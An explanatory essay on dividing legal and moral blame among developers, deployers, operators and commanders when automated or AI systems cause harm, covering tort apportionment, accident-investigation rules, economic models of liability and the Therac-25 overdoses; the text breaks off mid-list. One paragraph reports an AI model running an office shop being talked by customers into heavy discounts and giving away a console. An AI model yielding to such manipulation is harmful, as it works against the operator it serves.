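# Dividing Blame Among Designers, Operators and Commanders When Automated and AI Systems Cause Harm

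## The parties involved and what it means to divide fault

Automated systems fly airliners, deliver radiation treatment, screen job applicants and help armies pick targets. When one of them harms somebody, several people and organisations could usually have prevented it, so accident investigators, prosecutors, courts and legislators have to work out how much of the fault belongs to each. The problem is older than artificial intelligence. Many of the best-known accidents involved conventional software that followed fixed rules, and the law that courts apply to AI developed around cars, drugs and factory machines. AI mostly makes the problem harder, because it lengthens the chain of companies behind a product and because its makers cannot fully predict what it will do.

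### The chain from developer to victim

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot runs into a visitor, who is the victim. A developer trained the vision model that lets the robot recognise people. An integrator built the model into a robot and sold it. The deployer, which runs the warehouse, put the robot to work. An operator employed by the deployer supervised the robot from a screen with a stop button. A regulator may have approved the robot or written rules for machines like it. If the system were military, there would also be a commander, the officer with authority over the operation and a duty to control subordinates.

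These parties know different things. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Deployers understand their own use best but may never hear about weaknesses that developers or integrators have already found. Companies sometimes withhold that knowledge for commercial reasons, and sometimes don't realise they have created a risk. Other risks appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a robot's developer may know that the model misses people in dim light, and the warehouse manager may know that aisle 14 is dim, but neither knows that the robot is a danger to people there.

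The operator is there when things go wrong and can sometimes stop them, but rarely has a say in the design or the staffing. Operators' attention also drifts when a machine almost never fails. Madeleine Elish calls an operator who takes the blame anyway a "moral crumple zone". A commander decides what checks must come before a strike and how much time subordinates get for them, usually without knowing how the software produces its output. A regulator can keep a product off the market, but much of what it knows about the product comes from the company that wants to sell it. Victims tend to know and control the least, though the visitor may have walked past a warning sign.

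Reed and colleagues want regulators to allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the deployer still bearing most of it. Microsoft, which funded the research, is itself a developer and has an obvious interest in deployers bearing the larger share. The general principle is hard to dispute, but turning it into percentages is difficult.

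### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks "Whose fault was it?" may be asking what caused the harm. The dim light, the model's weakness and the operator's glance at a phone may all have caused the collision, and a cause doesn't have to involve wrongdoing.

Fault can also mean moral blame, which depends on what a person knew and could have done, or it can mean criminal guilt. To convict, a prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant broke a particular criminal law, usually with a guilty state of mind such as recklessness.

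Finally, a party may have to pay for harm even if it is not to blame. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that an employer may be liable for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. So if the warehouse operator was looking at a phone, the warehouse company may owe all the damages even if its managers did everything right. A prosecutor might charge only the operator on the same facts.

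### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have mostly focused on moral blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argued that many officials contribute to a government decision, so it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He wanted to judge each official by that person's own contribution, rather than blame whoever is at the top or everyone collectively. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Large teams write programs using parts that other teams wrote, so each contributor can blame somebody else, often honestly.

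AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, increase the number of parties involved. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act handles this badly. The Act gives separate duties to separate roles and relies on companies to disclose information to one another, which in their view does not solve the problem of fragmented responsibility.

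Andreas Matthias raised a different worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). A machine that learns may do things its maker could not have predicted and its operator could not have controlled. If people deserve blame only for what they control, nobody deserves blame for the harm that results. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits an atrocity, the programmer may have warned buyers that it was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

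The main reply is that the fault lies earlier, in decisions about design and deployment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but chose to drink and then to drive. A small case with no injuries illustrates this for AI. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but then lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. Although nobody decided to give away the console, somebody decided to let Claude run another shop after people had already watched customers exploit it.

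The reply works only if the earlier decision-maker could have foreseen the harm, and Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable. Whether an error counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how precisely it is described. No developer could foresee that its robot would hit a particular visitor on a particular afternoon, but it could foresee that a robot whose model misses people in dim light would sooner or later hit someone. The gap is therefore much narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggested, although it could still arise when a failure is truly novel.

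### Why accident investigators do not assign fault

Investigators of transport accidents are supposed to determine only what caused them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines a "probable cause", often with contributing factors, and recommends changes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties" and states that their purpose is not to determine liability or blame. Manufacturers and airlines may lend technical staff to an investigation, but not anyone who holds a legal position or represents claimants or insurers.

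The international rules for aviation accident investigation, set out in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, likewise make prevention the sole objective of an investigation. They recommend keeping any proceedings about blame separate. They protect witness statements and cockpit recordings because people may stop talking openly to investigators if these records appear in disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The 2024 edition keeps the no-blame objective.

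The United States goes further and keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil trials. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018), written by a Justice Department trial lawyer, traces the history of this rule. The Department of Commerce began investigating air crashes in 1926 and at first published some of its findings, but it stopped after the airlines objected. Officials worried that the reports would feed lawsuits that could ruin young companies. They also had no power to compel testimony and feared that pilots would not talk if their words became public. After a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, investigators issued contradictory explanations and had to retract them, which made secrecy hard to defend. In 1934 Congress required the government to publish a probable cause for every fatal crash and gave it the power to subpoena witnesses. In exchange, the reports would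 stay out of court.

The U.S. Code still forbids the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. In practice, courts have long admitted the facts that investigators collect and excluded only the Board's opinion about the cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* make the same distinction between a "factual accident report" and a "Board accident report". One worry behind the exclusion is that jurors would defer to an official finding instead of deciding for themselves. A Mississippi pipeline case that Rosa describes supports this worry. Neither side mentioned the statute, and the court excluded an expert because the expert's conclusions differed from the NTSB's.

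Another case in Rosa's article, *Knous v. United States*, shows how differently an investigation and a trial can treat the same conduct. A small plane crashed in bad weather in Mississippi, killing the pilot and his wife. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's decision to keep flying into known bad weather, and that an air traffic controller's failure to pass on precipitation information contributed. The plaintiffs included the finding about the controller in their complaint. When the government objected, they offered to rephrase it without naming the NTSB, but the judge refused, remarking that "passive voice may obscure who made the determination" but changes nothing else. After a trial, the court found that the controller had acted reasonably, having given the pilot three weather reports from other pilots, and that the government was not at fault. The two findings are compatible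 because an omission can contribute to a crash without being careless.

### When a party is liable at all

Before a court divides a loss, it must decide which parties are liable. In the United States this is mostly a matter of state law, and the usual basis is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the victim suffered an injury that would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection between the two is not too remote. According to an article in Lawfare, developers of the most advanced AI models already owe this duty to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom they have no contract.

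Proving the breach is the hard part, because a victim can hardly point to the faulty line in a neural network. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product law, which lets them infer a defect from the way a product failed.

Under strict liability, a party can be liable even if it took care. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) names two situations where this applies. One is unusual activity that stays highly dangerous even when people take care; the textbook example is blasting. The other is the commercial sale of a defective product. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list three recognised kinds of defect: design, manufacturing and warning. If every robot of a model has trouble seeing people in dim light, the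 design may be defective. If one robot leaves the factory with a loose camera, that is a manufacturing defect. If the manual fails to mention dim light, that is a warning defect.

Design defects matter most for software because every copy is the same. They are also the defects for which strict liability comes closest to negligence. Courts often ask whether a safer alternative design existed, and as Gabison and Xian note, this resembles asking whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer may also argue that it supplied a service and not a product, in which case negligence would normally apply instead.

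### Splitting a loss of $100,000

Suppose the visitor's damages total $100,000. For simplicity, assume the developer built the whole robot and sold it directly to the warehouse. A jury puts 10% of the fault on the visitor, 30% on the developer and 60% on the deployer.

*Comparative fault* reduces a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, so the visitor, at 10%, can recover $90,000. Pure comparative fault applies this reduction however large the share is. States with a 50% bar award nothing to a victim whose share reaches 50% (in some states, exceeds 50%). The bar doesn't affect a visitor who is 10% at fault, but if the jury had assigned the visitor 60%, they would recover $40,000 under the pure rule and nothing in a state with the bar.

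Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own percentage of the $90,000, so the developer owes $30,000 and the deployer owes $60,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the visitor may collect the full $90,000 from either one. A developer that pays it all can normally demand a *contribution* from the deployer. FindLaw notes that the law may divide contributions by fault, in which case the developer recovers $60,000, or equally, in which case it recovers $45,000.

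When both defendants are solvent and can seek contribution according to fault, the choice between several and joint liability mainly affects who must seek payment from whom. It matters much more when one defendant is bankrupt. If the deployer cannot pay anything, several liability leaves the visitor with $30,000 and $70,000 in uncompensated losses. Joint and several liability makes the developer pay $90,000 even though it bears only 30% of the fault, which gives it a reason to be careful about who buys its robots. In testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2011), one critic complained that a defendant only 1% at fault might have to pay the entire award. That complaint has some merit, but someone has to bear the unpaid share, and under several liability it is the injured person.

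Zavos, writing about California, argued for a compromise that spreads a bankrupt party's share over everyone else at fault, including the victim. The visitor is 10% at fault and the developer 30%, so the visitor would absorb $15,000 of the missing $60,000 and the developer $45,000. Texas has a different compromise, a threshold that its legislature revised in 2003. According to the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability*, a defendant pays only its own percentage unless it is 50% or more responsible. The deployer would therefore be liable for the full $90,000 and the developer only for its own share, so if the deployer is bankrupt, the visitor cannot recover the deployer's share from the developer.

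| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Victim bears | Developer pays if deployer is bankrupt | Victim bears if deployer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several, contribution by fault | $30,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Bankrupt share spread over all at fault | $30,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
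| Joint and several only at 50% or more | $30,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

States disagree about this, and the American Law Institute's *Torts* volume on apportionment sets out five "tracks" without choosing one. A state can also use different rules for different claims. In Connecticut, according to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), defendants in negligence cases start with several liability, and courts reallocate whatever the victim cannot collect, while product liability cases follow joint and several liability. Whether a victim sues the robot's maker for negligence or for a defective product can therefore determine who bears the risk that a defendant goes bankrupt.

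Companies can also change who finally pays with an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's liability. If the warehouse promised to indemnify the developer, the developer would end up paying nothing and the warehouse $90,000. The visitor never signed that contract, so the visitor can still sue the developer. If the warehouse goes bankrupt and can't pay, the developer will have to pay $30,000 or $90,000 itself, depending on the state.

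## What economic theory says about sharing liability

Economists care more about how rules for splitting a loss affect behavior before an accident than about who pays afterward. The rules can influence how much a developer tests and how many people a deployer puts on the night shift. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) assumes that a party that spends *x* on care leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible, so a developer should spend another $1m on testing if it prevents $3m of expected harm, but not if it prevents only $200,000.

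When only one party can prevent the accident, strict liability and negligence both work in theory. Strict liability makes the injurer pay for its own care and all the harm, so its private costs equal Shavell's sum. Under negligence, a court sets a standard of "due care" at the level that minimises the sum, and the injurer pays for the harm only if it fell short of that standard. Meeting the standard costs less than missing it and paying for the accident, so a sensible injurer meets it.

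The problem is harder when two parties can take precautions. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of failing if nobody takes precautions, and a failure would do $100m of harm. The developer can fix a weakness in the model for $6m, which cuts the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. The deployer can pay operators $4m to monitor the system, which cuts it by another 6 points. The fix prevents $10m of expected harm and the monitoring prevents $6m, so both are worth paying for. With both in place, the chance of failure is 4% and the total cost is $14m, of which $10m is precautions and $4m is expected harm.

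### The cheapest cost avoider

One approach is to make a single party bear the whole loss. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for choosing the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian observe that strict liability for AI providers would fit this principle, because users are often badly placed to spot defects in an AI agent and may be unable to repair those they find.

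In the example, the developer is the cheaper avoider, at $600,000 per percentage point compared with about $667,000 for the deployer. If the developer bears the full $100m, it buys the fix, but the deployer bears nothing and has no reason to pay for monitoring. The total cost is then $16m instead of $14m.

Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, which would make a second precaution a waste of money. Suppose the operators would mostly catch the same failures that the fix removes, so that monitoring lowered the risk by only 2 more points once the fix was in place. Monitoring would then prevent $2m of harm at a cost of $4m, and Calabresi's rule would give the right answer. Whether the rule works therefore depends largely on how much the precautions overlap. In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980), Landes and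 Posner distinguished cases where only one party should take care from cases where both should ("tortfeasor" is the legal word for a wrongdoer who owes damages). They saw a case for using indemnity to shift the whole loss to the one party who should take care, but when both should, the law has to motivate both.

### Why no fixed split works

The natural compromise of dividing the loss cannot give both firms enough reason to act in this example. Suppose the law makes both strictly liable and sets their shares in advance. The fix costs the developer $6m and prevents $10m of expected harm, so the developer would lose money on it unless it bore at least 60% of the loss. Monitoring costs the deployer $4m and prevents $6m of expected harm, so the deployer would have to bear at least two thirds. These minimum shares add up to about 127% of the loss.

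| Developer's share of the loss | Who takes precautions | Chance of an accident | Precautions plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one third | Deployer only | 14% | $18m |
| Between one third and 60% | Neither | 20% | $20m |
| 60% or more | Developer only | 10% | $16m |
| No split achieves this | Both | 4% | $14m |

An even split of liability is in the worst range, even though it sounds fair, because neither firm then does anything to prevent harm. A legislator who could only set fixed shares should give the developer at least 60% and accept that nobody will pay for monitoring.

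Fixed shares can work. A party will take a precaution if its share of the loss is at least the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents. If the fix cost $3m and prevented $10m of harm, and the monitoring cost $2m and prevented $6m, the firms would need to bear only 30% and 33%, so an even split would lead both to act. Dividing the loss therefore discourages worthwhile precautions that cost only somewhat less than the harm they prevent, but not those that cost far less.

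Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explains why the problem is so general. Holmström studied teams in which nobody can observe each member's effort, so pay can depend only on the team's output. If the members' shares add up to exactly that output, at least one member will put in too little effort, because each member does all of their own extra work but receives only part of what it adds. The same applies to safety spending when firms can adjust it in small amounts. Firms should spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm. A firm that bears 70% of the harm saves only 70 cents from that last dollar, so it stops too early, and its partner with 30% stops even earlier. Holmström's solution is to let the shares add up to more or less than the output, with an outsider paying or receiving the difference.

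Shares that respond to each party's behaviour can also leave a party paying for less than the harm it adds. In *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), Kornhauser and Revesz consider two firms that dump waste in the same landfill and pay for the damage in proportion to the amount each dumped. They assume that each extra ton does more damage than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the damage in millions of dollars is the square of the total tonnage. If each firm dumps one ton, the damage is $4m and each owes $2m. If one firm dumps a second ton, the damage rises by $5m to $9m, and that firm owes two thirds, or $6m. Its bill rises by $4m, and the other firm pays the remaining $1m of the increase. Under strict liability, this happens whether liability is joint or several, as long as both firms can pay.

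### Two rules that move both firms

Negligence avoids the problem by making each firm's liability depend on its own care. Suppose a court treats the fix as due care for the developer and monitoring as due care for the deployer, and if only one firm is careless, it pays for all the harm. If the deployer monitors, a developer that skips the fix saves $6m but faces a 14% chance of paying $100m, an expected cost of $14m, so it buys the fix. If the developer buys the fix, a deployer that skips monitoring saves $4m but faces a 10% chance of paying $100m, an expected cost of $10m, so it monitors.

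If both firms were careless, they would owe an expected $20m between them. The developer would stay careless only if its share were less than $6m, and the deployer only if its share were less than $4m. Those shares would total less than $10m, so however the court divides the $20m, at least one firm would do better by switching to due care.

Landes and Posner defended an old common-law rule that looked arbitrary. It let a victim collect all damages from one wrongdoer, who then had no right to contribution from the others. They argued that if courts set the standards of care correctly, sensible firms meet them, so it hardly matters how careless firms would have divided the damages.

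The form of liability still matters in one respect. Kornhauser and Revesz show that negligence works when a careless firm must pay for all the extra harm it causes, but can fail when the firm may subtract a share for somebody who was careful. If a court charged a careless developer only 40% of the loss because the careful deployer's use of the system had contributed the other 60%, the developer would expect to pay $5.6m and would skip the $6m fix. A court that divides damages strictly by fault avoids this, because a careful deployer has no fault to subtract. Their earlier article, *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), concluded that several of the apportionment rules common-law courts used were inefficient.

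The other rule that works is to make each firm bear the full loss, so that after an accident the developer and the deployer each pay $100m. The fix then saves the developer $10m and the monitoring saves the deployer $6m, so both firms act. The court doesn't need to know how careful they were.

The firms, however, pay $200m for $100m of harm. This is one of Holmström's unbalanced schemes, and someone has to receive the extra $100m. If the victims got it, they would profit from accidents. For cases where injurers and victims should both take care, Shavell notes that injurers could pay the state while victims bore their own losses. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a related proposal from the economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, who would charge each party for the marginal damage it causes. Those payments also add up to more than the victim lost. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in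 Risk-Averse Teams*, found that unbalanced schemes work for parties that care only about average costs, but not generally for those that dislike risk.

Two firms that each owe the full amount also have a reason to merge, since a single company would owe it only once. Merging would not reduce safety, because a company that builds and runs its own system bears the whole loss and would take both precautions even without rules on sharing liability.

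### Where the negligence rule breaks down

The negligence result depends on unreliable assumptions. It assumes that the court knows what care was due and can tell whether each firm took it, and that careless firms can pay. It also leaves out how often firms use the system.

#### Court error

Suppose the court always judges the deployer correctly but sometimes fails to hold a careless developer liable. If the developer skips the fix, its expected liability is $14m multiplied by the chance that the victim proves carelessness. When that chance is below about 43%, skipping the fix costs less than making it. Breach is hard to prove when a neural network fails, so the victim's chance could easily be lower than that.

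Errors in the other direction make firms overspend. Shavell shows that a firm that can't predict how a court will measure its care tends to take more than due care, as a margin of safety. Courts can also set the standard too high or too low. Suppose a court expects the developer to commission an audit as well as make the fix, and the audit does nothing to reduce the risk. The developer would pay up to $4m for the audit, because with only the fix it would face a 4% chance of owing $100m. If the audit cost more, the developer would make the fix, skip the audit and accept that a court would find it negligent. Setting the standard too low is worse in this example, because if the court asks only for a warning in the manual, the developer will print the warning and not make the fix.

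Finding out who was careless is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A negligence rule probably makes each disputed case more expensive, though strict liability leads to more cases.

#### Care that nobody can observe

A court can't include a precaution in its negligence standard if it can't observe that precaution. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court may be able to establish that the deployer employed enough operators, but not whether they were paying attention. It may have the developer's test results without knowing how seriously anyone took them. Negligence gives firms no reason to spend money on care that courts can't observe. Strict liability does, because the firm pays for the accident regardless of what the court can see.

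If only one firm's care is hidden, the law can combine strict liability with negligence. Suppose the developer's care is hidden, and the developer is liable for every accident unless the deployer was negligent, in which case the deployer pays. The deployer monitors because otherwise it would face a 10% chance of owing $100m. The developer expects to pay for any accidents that remain, so it makes the fix, which saves it $10m. Both firms take care, and together they pay exactly $100m for an accident. Shavell analyses the same structure for an injurer and a victim, calling it strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. It avoids Holmström's problem because the court can observe one party's care. If both firms' care is hidden, the combination also fails.

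Sometimes a court can't tell whose system caused the harm. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused it. If five companies' trading agents were equally likely to have placed a ruinous order, each has a 20% probability, so nobody pays. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) favours making each company pay in proportion to its probability. This resembles a fixed split, but only one of the five caused each accident, so a firm that pays 20% every time ends up paying for about as much harm as it causes, provided the court's estimates are accurate.

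#### Firms that can't pay

A firm can't lose more than it has. If a developer with $30m in assets owes $100m, it pays $30m and goes bankrupt, which makes it judgment-proof for the remaining $70m. Under the rule that each firm bears the full loss, the $6m fix would save this developer only 10% of $30m, or $3m, so it would not make the fix. It would need at least $60m in assets for the fix to pay for itself.

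Negligence works somewhat better. A careless developer faces a 14% chance of losing everything and a careful one owes nothing, so about $43m in assets is enough to make care worthwhile. Below that, neither rule gives the developer enough reason to take care, and raising its share of liability won't help because it already stands to lose all it has. Legislators can require firms to carry insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. According to Shavell, insurance preserves the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. An insurer that can't observe this has the same problem as the court.

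One firm's lack of assets can also change how the other behaves. Kornhauser and Revesz return to the landfill and suppose that one of the two firms has no assets, so it dumps as much as it likes. If the second firm is rich, joint and several liability is better than several liability because the firm faces the full cost of any waste it adds. If the second firm has moderate assets, the combined bill under joint and several liability may be so large that it prefers to dump freely too and go bankrupt if the damage appears. Under several liability, it would have stayed careful and solvent. They call this a "domino" effect. If the second firm is very poor, it is careless under both rules.

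They conclude that neither rule is better in general, and that the choice depends on how much the defendants can pay. For AI, this suggests that joint liability is a good way to make a very large developer care about the customers least able to pay damages, but a riskier way to discipline a small developer that sells to other small companies.

#### How often firms take the risk

Even when everyone takes due care, some risk remains, and under a negligence rule the victims bear it. In the example, this amounts to $4m of expected harm. If the two firms together gain $12m from using the system and spend $10m on precautions, they make $2m and go ahead. Once the victims' $4m is counted, the project loses $2m and shouldn't happen. Shavell states the general result that a firm that can avoid liability by being careful takes the right level of care but does too much of the activity.

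The combined rule corrects this because the developer pays for the remaining accidents and the firms no longer make a profit. Making each firm bear the full loss overcorrects. The firms would expect to pay $8m for accidents and $10m for precautions, so they would abandon a project worth $16m to them, even though its real cost is $14m.

The activity problem grows with the danger that remains when everyone is careful. The economic case for strict liability for blasting is that blasting stays dangerous even when done carefully. The same case applies to AI systems only to the extent that they stay dangerous after everyone has been careful.

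### Liability in prices and contracts

One objection to the table of fixed splits is that the developer and the deployer do business with each other, so they could agree to take both precautions. Doing so is in their joint interest because together they bear the whole $100m. Suppose the deployer bears the entire loss. The fix is worth $10m to the deployer and costs the developer $6m, so if the developer makes the fix and raises its price by $8m, each gains $2m. Gabison and Xian invoke the Coase theorem, which holds that parties that can bargain easily will reach an efficient arrangement however the law first assigns the rights. They suggest that AI providers may prefer such contracts because they can't anticipate how customers will use their systems and don't want to carry a risk they can't quantify. But Gabison and Xian add that courts and legislators must first make clear who is liable.

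Whether the bargain happens depends on what the buyer knows. According to Shavell, if customers can see how dangerous each firm's product is, firms take proper care even without liability, because customers pay less for a dangerous product. If customers know only the average danger across firms, no firm can charge more for being safer than its rivals, so without liability none takes care. Deployers of AI are probably somewhere between these cases, since they can test a model but can't watch the developer train it.

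Prices do not protect people who are not customers. A pedestrian, for example, cannot pay a carmaker less for a dangerous car. Strict liability fixes this by adding the expected harm to the firm's costs, which raises its price, so people buy fewer of the dangerous products. The firm pays the victim, but its customers bear part of the cost through the higher price.

### One AI provider and many competing firms

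Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this bargaining for AI. A single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
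3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own version.
4. The firms compete for customers.

In the basic version, the firms bear all the costs of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation, and the provider bears none. Safety training reduces these costs at a diminishing rate, following the scaling laws measured for language models. The provider's training helps every firm but is less relevant to each firm's work than the firm's own data.

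The provider pays for no accidents, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. It may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit, however, because it spends the money before the parties negotiate the fee and then captures only part of the benefit. In the $100m example, the fix costs the developer $6m and is worth $10m to the deployer. If the two split the $10m evenly in the negotiation, the developer would get back $5m and lose $1m.

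The shortfall can be large. Tsoy's formulas imply that a provider that charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power will collect a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. This assumes that its customers also invest in safety and that the data's value to them grows with the square root of the amount.

This doesn't necessarily make the final products less safe. In Tsoy's model, each firm has its own target level of safety and adds to whatever the provider supplies until it reaches that target. If the provider does less, the firms make up the difference, which is wasteful because each pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. Final safety falls only when the provider's training already exceeds the firms' target, so that they add nothing themselves. Competition also helps, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower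 costs and takes business from its rivals. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

In an appendix, Tsoy assumes the provider is liable too, and finds that the effect on safety depends on where the liability comes from. If a new law adds it to what the firms already owe, it has two opposite effects. The firms gain more from investing in safety because they all have more to lose from an accident. But the AI business also earns less, so they have less profit to protect by making it safe. The first effect is stronger when training can remove most of the accident costs, and the second is stronger when much of the cost would remain however much the firms spent.

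If the law instead moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety does not change. The provider raises its access fees to cover the liability, so the firms pay in fees what they used to pay in damages, and everyone's investments and profits stay the same. If providers could always pass on the full cost in this way, there would be little reason to argue over how to divide liability between developers and deployers.

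This result rests on strong assumptions. This version of the model assumes that the developer and each deployer negotiate over the deployer's safety spending as well as the fee, which isn't possible if that spending is hidden. It also assumes that nobody goes bankrupt. If the deployer can't pay damages, moving liability to the developer puts it on someone who can, and the two firms together have more to lose than before.

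Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic harm. Tsoy models smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as firms add training data, and assumes their cost is small compared with the firms' business. A provider can add the expected cost of bad travel advice to the price of a subscription, but it is much less clear that it could do the same for an accident that would cost more than the provider is worth. Pass-through is therefore least reliable for catastrophic harms, which worry people most.

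### When a weak safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result with a simpler model, which concerns minimum safety standards rather than liability. A generalist company builds an AI model to some level of safety, and then a specialist company adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and the two companies agree on how to split that revenue before either invests. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

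Suppose the generalist and the specialist share revenue equally and every other number in the model is 1. Without regulation, each builds in 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4, which is below the unregulated level. The generalist can then spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.4 alone. The generalist gives up a little revenue but saves all of its safety costs, and the product ends up with 0.4 units of safety instead of 0.5.

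| Rule | Safety from generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that however the companies divide revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak standard on the specialist alone will backfire in this way. Standards on both companies can have the opposite effect, as in the last row of the table, where safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company already wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust its promise to do so, and the regulation makes those promises binding.

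Tsoy finds no such backfiring: minimum standards on either the provider or the firms never reduce total safety investment, although very strict ones may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences between the models seem to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety however much the generalist has invested, so a generalist that invests less gets a worse product and less revenue. A standard removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall, which Tsoy's firms do even without a standard. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fee after investing, so its customers pay it less if it leaves safety work to them, while Laufer and colleagues' generalist agrees its share of the revenue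 before investing.

Real markets contain both kinds of deal. A developer that sets its prices after training a model is closer to Tsoy's provider, and one that signs a long revenue-sharing contract in advance is closer to Laufer and colleagues' generalist. The second kind is the concern if courts hold only deployers to a standard of care, because a negligence standard works much like a minimum safety level. If the standard is undemanding, the developer may leave deployers to meet it alone.

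## Radiation overdoses: Therac-25 and Panama

Economic models of liability assume that somebody can find out what each party did before an accident. For the best-known software accidents in medicine, finding that out took years, and the record is still incomplete. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that ran on conventional software, not AI. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects.

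No government held a formal inquiry. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators, many of which are not public. They could establish what AECL told hospitals and regulators, and usually when, but had to infer most of their account of how AECL developed and tested the software. They knew that one person wrote it over several years, adapting code from an older machine, but could learn nothing about that person's training. They also couldn't determine which faults caused the first three overdoses.

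A normal single dose is about 200 rads.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Effect on the patient | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | The machine could not do this |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin ulcer, surgery, some scarring | The machine could not do this |
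| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | The machine could not do this |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's later test | Died after three weeks | Could not reproduce the fault at first |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 | A software fault, after a week of hardware checks |

### Two software faults and a missing safeguard

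The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam and spread it out with magnets. For X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, in which the beam was supposed to stay off. The strong beam was extremely dangerous if it came on without the target and filter in place.

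The Tyler overdoses came from a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once. It went like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen, which the software treated as the end of data entry.
2. One routine loaded the X-ray settings and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
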